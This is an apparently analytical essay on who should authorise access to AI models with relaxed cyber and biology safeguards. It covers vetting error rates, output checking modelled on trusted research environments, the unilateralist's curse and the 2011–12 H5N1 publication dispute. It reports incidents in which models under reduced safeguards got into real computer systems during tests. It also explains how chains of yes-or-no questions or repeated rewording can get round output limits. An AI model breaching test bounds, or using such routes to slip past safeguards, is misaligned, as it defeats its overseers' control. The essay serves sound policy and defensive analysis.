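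Anthropic's planned system for customers who store their own data will automatically look for patterns of misuse or signs of stolen logins and warn the customer's own staff, without Anthropic's employees having to review anything. This should work well against stolen logins, because a bank wants to know at once if a stranger is using its account. It is weaker against an insider on the security team, who might be the person reading the warnings, and weaker still if the organisation itself is malicious. A small hospital may also have nobody to read a warning at night.

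Monitoring has also been patchy where safeguards were lowest. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Outside evaluators and some early partners were using models with reduced cyber safeguards. In incidents disclosed that summer, models in such tests got into real computer systems, although nobody doubted the evaluators' honesty. Anthropic now asks evaluators to monitor tests continuously and stop any run that goes out of bounds. At the end of August it was still preparing similar guidance for partners with access to Mythos 5.

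Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can misuse them. Under the Cyber Verification Program's seven-day limit, an API key stolen at a random moment would work for about three and a half more days on average. In the worked example, nine such thefts would allow roughly a month of misuse a year, compared with a full year for the one undetected malicious applicant. Expiring keys can therefore make mistaken approval the bigger problem again. But a few days is still long enough to plan an attack on a hospital, and a thief who controls the analyst's computer may be able to take the next key too.

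From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access and will require login methods that resist phishing, as its higher tiers already do. This should stop many thieves who trick users into revealing their passwords, but not a colleague who borrows an unlocked laptop.

Seat limits reduce the number of people who could misuse their access, lose a login or leak information. This makes an incident at any one customer unlikely, but incidents are still likely across a programme with many customers. Lindner thought a leak of Mythos was "bound to happen" because about 40 companies had access, which probably meant thousands of employees. Suppose again that each account has a one in 1,000 chance of theft in a year. An organisation that fills all 75 seats in Red Team Access has about a 7% chance of losing at least one account, and an organisation with 25 seats has about a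 2.5% chance. If 50 organisations each fill 25 seats, the chance that at least one account is stolen is about 71%.

Anthropic's upper tiers admit only members of the team named in the customer's application, so they restrict who gets access as well as how many people do. On the Team plan, however, Defense Access covers every user, including people who never do security work. Covering everyone is defensible for malware analysis but would be a poor model for a biology scheme.

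These controls do little to stop approved users from passing on what they learn. Anthropic lets approved testing firms give their clients only finished work that staff have reviewed, not access to the model or its raw output. This limits use of the model to vetted people, but the knowledge can still spread, and a developer that monitors conversations doesn't see what users do with an answer after reading it.

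### The figures that no programme publishes

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the numbers about their access programmes needed to replace the assumptions in the worked example. They don't say how many people apply, how many they refuse, or how many refusals they later reverse. They also don't report how many approved users they remove for misuse, how many approved accounts thieves take over, or how long it takes to notice. Microsoft and Fortra don't publish such figures for their schemes either.

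The available figures don't measure how well vetting prevents misuse. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this total doesn't give the rate of misuse among vetted users. The cases in its September 2026 threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, all involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos might be absent because vetting worked, because few people had access, or because misuse went unnoticed. Fable is also absent, but vetting can't be the reason, because Anthropic had opened that model to the public.

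A programme could estimate some of the missing figures without waiting for an attack. It could have testers submit false applications and count how many the reviewers approve, much as companies test staff with fake phishing emails. A second reviewer could re-examine a random sample of refusals without knowing the original decision, which would show how many honest people the programme turns away. Stolen accounts are harder to count because some thefts go undetected, but the programme could at least publish the number it detects and how many days each thief had access.

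## Whether analysis can be kept apart from production

An authoriser can restrict both who may use a model with relaxed safeguards and what it tells them. A thief with a stolen login or a malicious insider would then learn little of use. This works only if the model can analyse dangerous material without giving practical help to someone who wants to use that material.

OpenAI's researchers think a model can often keep analysis apart from production. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that many dual-use questions can be answered safely at a high level, and that the danger comes from answers detailed enough to act on. On this view, a model could tell a virologist what a paper found and why it matters for public health, while leaving out anything a laboratory would need.

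Others think a good explanation can itself help an attacker. Carter and Butchello point out that vaccine developers use AI tools to learn how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads, and that the same information could help someone design a more harmful variant. Such a tool only assesses viruses, but an attacker could use its assessments to choose between designs. Chris Anley makes much the same argument about software, objecting that nobody can cleanly separate offensive from defensive security requests.

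### Five kinds of output

The table lists what a model could produce for each of the three analysts, from least to most hazardous. Each output leaves a malicious reader with less work to do than the one above it.

| Output | Malware on the ward computer | Captured manual | Virology paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no label | Whether the program is malicious | Whether the manual contains weapons instructions | Whether the paper is about transmissibility |
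| Summary | What the program does to a computer | What the chapters cover and who they are for | The question, the approach and the main result |
| Account of how it works | How the program gets in, hides and sends data out | How the group trains its recruits and why it uses its methods | Why the change made the virus spread more easily |
| Correction of errors | A repair that makes the program run | Which instructions are wrong and what would fix them | What went wrong in an experiment and how to redo it |
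| Improved version | A variant that antivirus software misses | A clearer manual with working instructions | A design for a virus that spreads more easily still |

The top of the table is easy to separate from the bottom. Identifying malware as malicious tells its author nothing new, and protecting the ward does not require a stealthier version. For ordinary users, developers tend to draw the line in the middle. Anthropic allows users to reverse engineer malware but not to debug it. Under OpenAI's policy, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which can include giving step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting and suggesting ideas. If someone asks how car thieves work, for example, the model may give only a broad overview of commonly known methods.

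The ranking holds within each column but not across columns. A summary of the virology paper could contribute to far more harm than a repaired copy of the malware, so the same limit won't suit all three analysts.

### Where the ranking fails

A one-word answer can be among the most dangerous. If the terrorism researcher asks whether a device in the manual would explode, the answer is only a label, but it would also help a would-be bomber. "Yes" confirms that the instructions are worth following, and "no" saves the bomber a failed attempt.

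A user can also build a detailed answer from many labels. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one option from about a million (2^20). Malware authors do something similar when they run a program through antivirus scanners, change it and try again until nothing flags it. Keeping answers short therefore achieves little unless the developer also watches for long runs of related questions.

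Some legitimate jobs consist largely of correction. A referee finds a paper's errors so that its authors can fix them, and a model that may only summarise the paper is little help with this. A model could instead be allowed to check the statistics and point out that the data don't support a conclusion, but not to propose a better experiment. However, the more precisely it describes a fault, the more easily a skilled reader can work out the remedy.

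### Rules based on topic, task, purpose and output

A topic rule allows or blocks a whole subject, as in Yuan and colleagues' example, "never answer virology requests". Such a rule is simple and would prevent much dangerous help, but it would also turn away virologists, vaccine developers and students revising for exams. It would also miss dangerous requests on subjects nobody thought to list.

A task rule permits some operations and forbids others, whoever is asking. Anthropic's tiers, which separate malware analysis from exploit development, are task rules. The OpenAI rule on transforming user-supplied material, as summarised by thezvi, is another, and it would give a terrorist recruit the same translation of a manual as a terrorism researcher. A task rule against repairing malware blocks a hospital's analyst as well as a criminal.

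A rule based on stated purpose depends on what users reveal about themselves. Yuan and colleagues used two wordings to ask o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse requests that seemed malicious, for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious. A purpose rule therefore lets through people who hide a bad purpose and can block honest people who phrase a request clumsily.

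Refusing people who openly say they want to hurt someone has very little downside, though, and Anthropic does so in every tier. OpenAI's policy is to deny such people even information it would give anyone else. A model could still refuse the terrorism researcher by accident, because a captured manual is full of threats that the model might mistake for the researcher's own.

An output rule applies to the model's answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to follow such a rule. Each answer to a safety-related prompt got a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was their product, *r* = *hs*. A severely unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, so the model learns to help as far as the policy allows and to suggest safe alternatives. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered, it withheld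 the figures, recommended professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

Because the scores multiply, a borderline answer can outscore a safe one. An answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 scores 0.54, while a fully safe answer with *h* = 0.5 scores 0.5. Severe violations score zero for safety, so this weakness should mainly affect minor violations.

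Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled comparison, a model trained on outputs was safer on dual-use prompts than a similar model trained to refuse, and about as safe on malicious ones. The method also made models more helpful and their remaining failures less severe. But the graders judged safety by OpenAI's own policies, so the results can't show whether those policies allow and prohibit the right things.

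*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It tested models on sets of prompts with the same task but different apparent intents. Models that looked safe on average could treat matched prompts inconsistently or change their behaviour after a minor rewording. They also sometimes gave abstract answers that were still unsafe.

Output rules also frustrate honest people who need the details, since a licensed pyrotechnician gets the same template as everyone else. Even so, output is probably the best basis for the main rule, because a dangerous answer does the same damage whatever reason the user gave for wanting it. The permitted level of detail should depend on the topic. A full explanation of how a piece of malware works is usually acceptable, but a precise explanation of what makes a biological virus spread more easily may not be.

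### Harmless facts that become harmful together

A rule that judges one answer at a time can miss harm that comes from combining answers. Organisations that publish statistics from confidential records face the same problem, though their risk is easier to calculate. Suppose one table shows that 40 people in a district have HIV, and another shows 39 for the same district excluding one small village. Neither number looks risky alone, but subtracting them reveals that exactly one person in the village has HIV, and the neighbours may be able to guess who.

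The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing NHS patient records. OpenSAFELY already made researchers hide very small counts, and its *Updated disclosure control guidance* now requires them to round counts as well. Rounding to the nearest five would turn both numbers in the example into 40, so the subtraction would reveal nothing. OpenSAFELY's checkers also have to consider what the same project and similar ones have released, but they concede that they can't consider everything already public.

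*Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments* (Baragilly, Topham and colleagues, 2026) uses invented patients to recreate a less obvious case from a hospital research centre in Birmingham. A researcher had asked to take some machine-learning models out of the centre, and one of them contained patient measurements from its training data. The measurements had been rescaled as *z* = (*x* − *m*)/*d*, where *x* is the original value, *m* the average and *d* the standard deviation, a measure of spread, so they no longer looked like pulse rates or temperatures. But the researcher had also asked for the population averages and standard deviations needed to reverse the calculation. If the average pulse is 80 and the standard deviation is 10, a stored value of 1.5 becomes 80 + 1.5 × 10 = 95. Staff noticed the problem and removed the data before release.

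Dangerous knowledge is harder to check because no formula shows what several findings reveal together. Someone reviewing a summary for the virologist would need to know the field well enough to recognise this. They would also need to see the answers the user had already received, since summaries that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. The nearest equivalent to rounding is to give conclusions without methods, which American advisers recommended for two bird flu papers in 2011.

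### The Five Safes

Secure research environments, also called trusted research environments, let researchers analyse confidential records on a system that the data's custodian controls and take away only their results. The UK has around 100 such environments for health data, according to *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026).

Many of them follow the Five Safes, a framework that Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) developed in 2003. The middle column of the table draws on the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*, and the last column shows how a university might apply the same idea to the captured manual.

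| Element | Confidential records | Captured manual |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Trained and authorised researchers | A terrorism researcher whose employer vouches for them |
| Safe projects | Research for the public good that the data's owner has approved | An approved study of how the group trains recruits |
| Safe settings | A secure system that prevents unauthorised use | A model on the university's own secure server, with no way to copy text out |
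| Safe data | Records without names and other identifying details | A copy of the manual without its weapons instructions |
| Safe outputs | Results that a checker has screened before release | A report that a specialist has screened before release |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's access schemes already check people, projects and settings. Classifiers may block some of the model's answers, but nobody reads an answer before the approved user does.

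At OpenSAFELY, people check results before they are released. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) explains that researchers first view their results inside the secure system and check them for privacy risks. They then fill in a form describing what each file shows and what they have done to protect patients. Two trained checkers independently review each file and approve it, ask for changes or reject it. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* sets a target of five working days for a reply. Checkers may also reject a file because of its type, without having to judge how risky its contents are.

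### Findings without access to the model

Anthropic uses a similar control when a security firm wants to use a relaxed model on its customers' behalf. The firm must qualify for a tier, then get separate approval for each service it offers. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's own staff run the model on the customer's code or systems. The customer never prompts the model and receives only reviewed work, such as a report of findings or repaired code. A company officer must approve the service, and Anthropic may remove a firm from the programme for serving customers without approval.

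At first, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. It now also considers constrained products, in which customers use software built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. A scanner that returned only a list of flaws might qualify. These products are limited to defensive work, and the firm offering them must let Anthropic retain data. Anthropic doesn't yet accept unconstrained products, such as a chatbot that passes customers' prompts to the model.

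Keeping customers away from the prompt matters at least as much as reviewing the results. A customer who can't ask follow-up questions can't use 20 labels to narrow down a million possibilities. The firm's staff can still ask them, so the arrangement depends on their honesty. Unlike OpenSAFELY's checkers, they also have a commercial reason to give customers what they want. Even finished work can help an attacker, because a skilled reader can tell from repaired code where the flaw was, and some people won't have installed the repair.

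### How reliable output checks are

Output checking can be fairly quick. According to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), OpenSAFELY received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and its checkers completed 91% of reviews within seven days. In a sample of 75 requests, about 55% of reviews took less than ten minutes. These figures show that checking is practical, but they don't measure how often the checkers missed something.

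When Baragilly and colleagues searched the medical literature in September 2024, they found only one publication that directly addressed the risk of data leaving secure environments, and no systematic review that measured it. In the interview study *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, 15 of 22 participants knew of no gaps in their export checks. The others worried about human error, screenshots and unfamiliar file types that might hide data.

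Baragilly and colleagues recreated two more cases from the Birmingham centre. In one, a file reporting an AI model's performance also contained the patient data used to train it. In the other, a report that looked like an ordinary web page had whole spreadsheets encoded inside it. Standard programming tools gave no warning. An unusually large file sometimes prompted a closer look, but a small file can also contain patient data. The centre's staff caught all these problems, so the cases show that careful checkers can find hidden data, but not how much they miss.

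A second checker helps if the two make different mistakes. At the ONS, two people independently review every output by hand, according to DARE UK's *Early Adopters*, which describes projects run by a British programme for research on sensitive data. If each missed one leak in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one leak in 100 would get past both. But two checkers who don't know that a machine-learning model can contain patient data will both miss that kind of leak. DARE UK's *SACRO Midpoint Presentation* (2023) reported a wide range of skills and experience among checkers. The Greater Manchester Care Record required another analyst to check results but had no technical means of enforcing this, according to *The challenges of replication*.

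Software may make checking more consistent. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, describes a tool that groups statistics that have the same privacy risks, so that it can treat a pie chart like a table of counts. One Scottish data centre tried it on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. That is encouraging, but it is one centre's judgement, and it doesn't show how accurate the human checkers were. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of dangerous ideas for a tool to use.

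UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, restricted downloads of that data from its platform but let researchers download their results without screening them. In April 2026 it learned that someone was offering some of the volunteers' data for sale on a Chinese website. UK Biobank (2026) found three listings connected with approved research at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account. The data didn't include names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought it.

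UK Biobank closed the platform until it could introduce checks, which it expected to run by hand at first and automatically from early 2027. Its oversight committee wrote that a repeat "should no longer be possible" after that. This is probably too confident, because patient data can easily be hidden in ordinary-looking files. Still, a check would catch someone who simply tried to export a table of volunteers, even with a borrowed login.

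Checking for danger would be harder than checking for privacy. A privacy checker looks for records of real people and can apply numerical rules, whereas someone checking the terrorism researcher's report has to judge how much it would help an unknown reader. The checks would also suit a finished report much better than a conversation, because few people would wait five days before asking their next question.

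### Two ways to study the captured manual

In a secure environment, removing the weapons instructions from the manual would probably do more good than any check on the researcher's report, because a model can't correct instructions it has never received. But technical details can help date a manual or link it to another group, so the researcher would lose some evidence. Someone with permission to read the whole manual would also have to decide what to remove.

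Secure environments protect patient records partly because nobody can memorise thousands of them, but a researcher could easily remember one correction to a bomb design after leaving. So if a model is given a bomb-making manual with the instructions left in, it must still refuse to correct them, however secure the environment is.

A managed service would keep such corrections from the researcher. Trained staff at a specialist centre would question the model and send back a reviewed report on the manual's date, origins and training methods. The researcher couldn't follow up an odd phrase immediately and would have to trust the staff to ask good questions.

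Anthropic's managed services cover only cybersecurity, so the researcher would need a different scheme. In October 2026 Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the model's capabilities are more likely to be passed on or repurposed. A similar policy for terrorism research could exclude many of the centres with the most experience of captured manuals.

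The researcher may have a good reason to ask whether the instructions work, such as judging how dangerous the group is. A reviewer could release a single grade for the whole manual, such as "mostly competent", without saying which instructions work. This resembles the rule against publishing small counts and has the same weakness. If the manual describes only one device, a reader can tell from the grade whether that device works.

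## Whether one authoriser or several should decide

If one specialist centre won't grade the captured manual, the terrorism researcher can ask another. Developers, governments and review boards can also disagree about the same applicant, and the outcome depends on how many of them must approve.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of people who can each release something without the others' consent. Each wants to release it only if that would do more good than harm, but they estimate the effect separately and make mistakes. If the release would do more harm than good, the person who most overestimates the benefit is the most likely to go ahead, and so decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas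 Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, even though nobody is selfish or biased.

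The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any one member of a group can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four support.

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Most officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, for example, presumably thought it wrong to do so, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on the objection. It has some force for AI access, because where one approval is enough, a researcher with a good but unpopular project, such as exposing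 weaknesses in a developer's own safeguards, needs to convince only one authoriser.

### Five authorisers with a 10% error rate

Suppose five authorisers judge each request independently, and each makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. If one approval is enough, a harmful request fails only when all five refuse it. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the request passes 41% of the time. If all five must approve, the same calculation applies to legitimate requests, and 41% of them fail.

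| Approvals needed | Harmful requests that pass | Legitimate requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority does far better than a single authoriser, who would get 10% of both kinds wrong. The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz described the two extremes in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). If either of two people can accept a project, the organisation takes on more bad projects, and if both must agree, it turns down more good ones. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added that committees can avoid some of the worst errors but take a lot of working time.

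A majority isn't always the best rule, because one mistake may do more harm than the other. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, account for this with a number, *κ* (kappa), which is the odds that a request is harmful, multiplied by the harm from approving a harmful request and divided by the harm from refusing a legitimate one. With the five authorisers above, a majority is best if *κ* is between 1/9 and 9. Between 9 and 729, requiring four approvals is best, and above 729, requiring all five is.

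Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. If approving it does 50 times as much harm as refusing an honest analyst, as might be true of help with malware, *κ* is about 0.05 and two approvals are enough. If it does 10,000 times as much harm, as might be true in virology, *κ* is about 10 and four approvals are best. Giving every authoriser a veto would require it to do about 730,000 times as much harm.

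### Shared information and shared incentives

The 0.9% figure depends on the authorisers making different mistakes. If all five always made the same mistakes, every row of the table would show 10% in both columns, and four of the authorisers would add nothing.

Researchers have measured this problem in panels of AI models, which developers might well use to screen applications. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. A panel of *k* judges is equivalent to roughly *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes, where *φ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In the main test *φ* was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. On one set of questions, their unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time,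 whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Adding more judges doesn't eliminate mistakes when the judges tend to make the same ones. Li and Hai collected more than 174,000 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. Models from different families had an average error correlation of about 0.6 on the measure used in their formula. If each judge is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a majority vote of infinitely many judges an error rate of Φ(−1.28/√0.6), or about 5%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A majority vote of five equally accurate but independent judges would have a lower error rate. Choosing the number of approvals required based on the correlations and how serious each kind of error is still reduced the models' losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. Most of that gain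 came from accounting for the seriousness of the errors.

These studies tested models, and human reviewers may be more independent of one another. But if five companies hired the same identity-checking firm and it missed a forged passport, all five would accept the passport, however carefully their own staff read the rest of the application.

Sharing information can also make a group more accurate if its members know different things. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, five people who averaged their estimates would release something with a true value of −1 only about 1.3% of the time, compared with 58% if each acted alone. An intelligence agency that knows about an applicant's hidden owner should therefore tell the other reviewers if it can, though sometimes sharing the evidence would itself reveal something dangerous.

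Shared incentives can push authorisers' errors in the same direction. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) argues that a developer may favour a form of access that brings in more paying customers even if it also helps malicious ones. Suppose competition for customers raised each authoriser's rate of wrongful approvals from 10% to 20%. A panel of five deciding by majority would then approve 5.8% of harmful requests instead of 0.9%. A panel made up only of competing developers would therefore be a weaker safeguard than one that also included people with no commercial interest in granting access.

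### Trying one developer after another

An analyst who can apply to several developers needs only one approval. If each developer independently approves 10% of malicious applicants by mistake, a malicious applicant has a 19% chance of approval when applying to two developers and a 41% chance when applying to five. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which one developer releases an equally capable model without restrictions and malicious users switch to it.

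Honest applicants also benefit from being able to apply to more than one developer. If two developers' refusals were independent, only one in 100 honest applicants would be refused by both. But someone without an employer may be refused by both, just as they may be refused each time they apply to the same developer.

For one developer's approval to substitute for another's, their models also have to be similarly capable. In the spring of 2026, a defender whom Anthropic hadn't chosen for Project Glasswing could apply to OpenAI, which by then planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). But on a test cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. While one developer is that far ahead, only that developer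 can authorise access to the strongest capability.

Developers could make it harder for applicants to shop around for approval by telling each other whom they had refused. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs a confidential information exchange for its members. Its *Progress Update* says that members share information about jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and potential attackers, but doesn't mention refused applicants.

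If every developer rejected anyone whom another had refused, an applicant would need approval from all of them instead of just one. With five developers, the share of honest applicants shut out everywhere would rise from 0.001% to 41%. Sharing evidence, such as a forged certificate or a confirmed attack, would be safer than sharing verdicts, because each developer could still judge the evidence separately.

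Bostrom and colleagues suggest another remedy, which needs no communication. Someone who knows that others can also act should demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model, a person alone should act if the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of four people should act only if it is above 1. Under this rule, a developer with several competitors would set a higher standard than a monopolist, but competition for customers gives it an incentive to set a lower one.

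Some applicants need several approvals in a row, which gives each authoriser a veto, even if nobody planned it. For example, a university researcher may win access from a developer and then need the university's permission to use it. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes. Eight or nine didn't clearly offer a way to start the intended work without the researcher's institution, and between five and seven didn't state who would be liable if something went wrong.

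### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets to study how flu spreads in humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent a similar one to *Nature*.

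The US government had funded both studies and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. The board unanimously recommended publishing the main results without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. Statements reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show that the health department agreed in December 2011 and sent the advice to the authors and journals as non-binding recommendations. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025), but both journals held the papers back.

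Some scientists needed the missing details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government promised a secure way to share them but didn't have one in time. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers, since one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one journal was international. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, American policy also offered no option between leaving fundamental research open and classifying it, except export controls.

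In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They agreed that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing redacted details, and most preferred to publish in full later. Paul Keim, the chair of the American board, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the studies, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012). Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, objected that how safe is safe enough is a question of values for society to decide, not experts "who have a horse in the race".

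The American board met again at the end of March, this time with revised papers, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't enable misuse in the near term, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone make a dangerous virus, and that its benefits for disease surveillance would come later. Both sides wanted a way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them.

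The papers and the evidence had changed before the reversal, so it doesn't show that the first recommendation was wrong. But the board's original compromise was also impractical because there was no sharing system.

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication but had no law designed for the purpose, so they used export controls, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence. He applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and published in June.

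| Body | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| American biosecurity board | Advise the US government | Stop publication or choose who received the withheld details |
| WHO meeting | Recommend a course that researchers and editors might accept | Bind the journals or any government |
| *Science* and *Nature* | Publish, delay or reject the papers | Stop the authors from releasing their findings elsewhere |
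| Dutch government | Require a licence for Fouchier's paper | Control Kawaoka's paper |

Fouchier's paper therefore needed approval from both a journal and a government. Kawaoka's needed only a journal's approval, and *Nature*'s editor said after the board's vote that the journal would publish the paper as soon as possible, subject to any legal issues. If the Dutch had refused the licence, a similar American paper would still have come out. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can recreate the curse between countries in this way, because the most permissive country decides for the rest.

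The two bodies weren't independent either. Keim, who chaired the American board, attended the WHO meeting. So did Fouchier and Kawaoka, who later discussed their papers with the board. Their explanations may have corrected misunderstandings, but both bodies heard from the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. In the summer of 2015, an appeal court annulled that ruling because the centre had received its licence and so had nothing to complain about, which left the main question undecided. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, noted that the legal basis for requiring such licences was still unclear. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent advisory commission to help scientists with these decisions.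 The government declined in October 2014, saying that two of its own offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the academy, told The Trench that neither office was independent.

### Dividing the work

Much of the confusion over bird flu research arose because nobody had settled in advance who would decide what. The United States responded in 2013 with a framework for funding similar H5N1 research. Epstein describes its three parts: a published definition of the experiments that needed extra review, seven conditions that every project had to meet, and a review above the funding agency. The higher-level reviewers could block funding, but the agency could still reject a project they had approved. The framework moved the decision from the finished paper to the proposal, but it covered only research that the health department funded.

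The work of controlling access to AI models could be divided in a similar way. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) favours several partly independent centres that watch one another and each have a power the others lack. This is different from having five bodies vote on every applicant. The hospital analyst might deal only with the developer, while other bodies set the rules and check the results.

Legislators or regulators could decide which categories of task need special approval and how many authorisers must agree. They would need test results from developers to know what the models can do. A public body is slow, but the categories rarely have to change quickly.

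The developer alone could approve users for ordinary malware analysis. The virologist's request could go to both the developer and specialists, and if the work was especially dangerous, both would have to agree. Giving each a veto would turn away more honest applicants, so few tasks should require both to agree.

Whoever decides should also give reasons. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that restricting models by a letter that gives no explanation creates the most uncertainty and pushes users towards rival suppliers. A refused applicant who learns only that they are "ineligible" can't correct a mistake. But a malicious applicant can learn from detailed reasons what to fake next time. The authoriser could give the applicant a general reason, such as missing proof of employment, and keep the full reasons for whoever hears an appeal.

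An auditor should examine approvals and refusals but have no part in making them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists risks of provider-controlled access, including discriminatory refusals, sudden withdrawal and political capture, and calls for records of who received access, how often providers refused defensive work and how long fixes took to reach users. An auditor could use such records to check whether a restriction gave defenders a useful head start. The auditor could also send identical false applications to several authorisers. If they all approved the same ones, requiring several approvals would add little protection.

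An appeal gives every refused applicant a second chance, including the malicious ones. If the appeal body also had a 10% error rate and judged independently, a malicious applicant would be as likely to win approval as one who tries two developers. But an appeal body can read the first reviewer's reasons, whereas a second developer may not know that another has refused the applicant. The appeal body should therefore catch more liars than a second developer would, provided it makes its own enquiries and doesn't just defer to the first decision.

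An outside appeal body could also have reopened OpenAI's mistaken revocations of August 2026, which the company's support staff could not undo. The Dutch case suggests approved applicants should be able to appeal too, at least against conditions they think the authoriser had no right to impose.

### Speed, secrecy and blame

A single authoriser can usually decide faster. If five reviewers work at the same time and each independently meets a two-day deadline 90% of the time, all five meet it in only 59% of cases. Reviewers who wait for one another take longer still. Dividing the work doesn't have to cause this delay, because a body that sets categories or audits past decisions doesn't hold up the next application.

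In an emergency, any of the bodies could be allowed to suspend a user for a few days, with a second body deciding whether to end the access permanently. This would make the unilateralist's curse milder because the suspension could be undone, so one overcautious body could block honest people only briefly.

A single authoriser can also keep secrets better, because fewer people learn about an intelligence source or an unpatched flaw, and some evidence may be too sensitive to leave the government at all. But the same secrecy can hide arbitrary decisions. AP reported that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A company that officials had left out could not get the model by applying to OpenAI instead. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes continuing confusion about the "trusted partner" programme that grants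 early access to new models. An appeal judge with a security clearance could see the secret evidence without publishing it, although the applicant would have to trust the judge.

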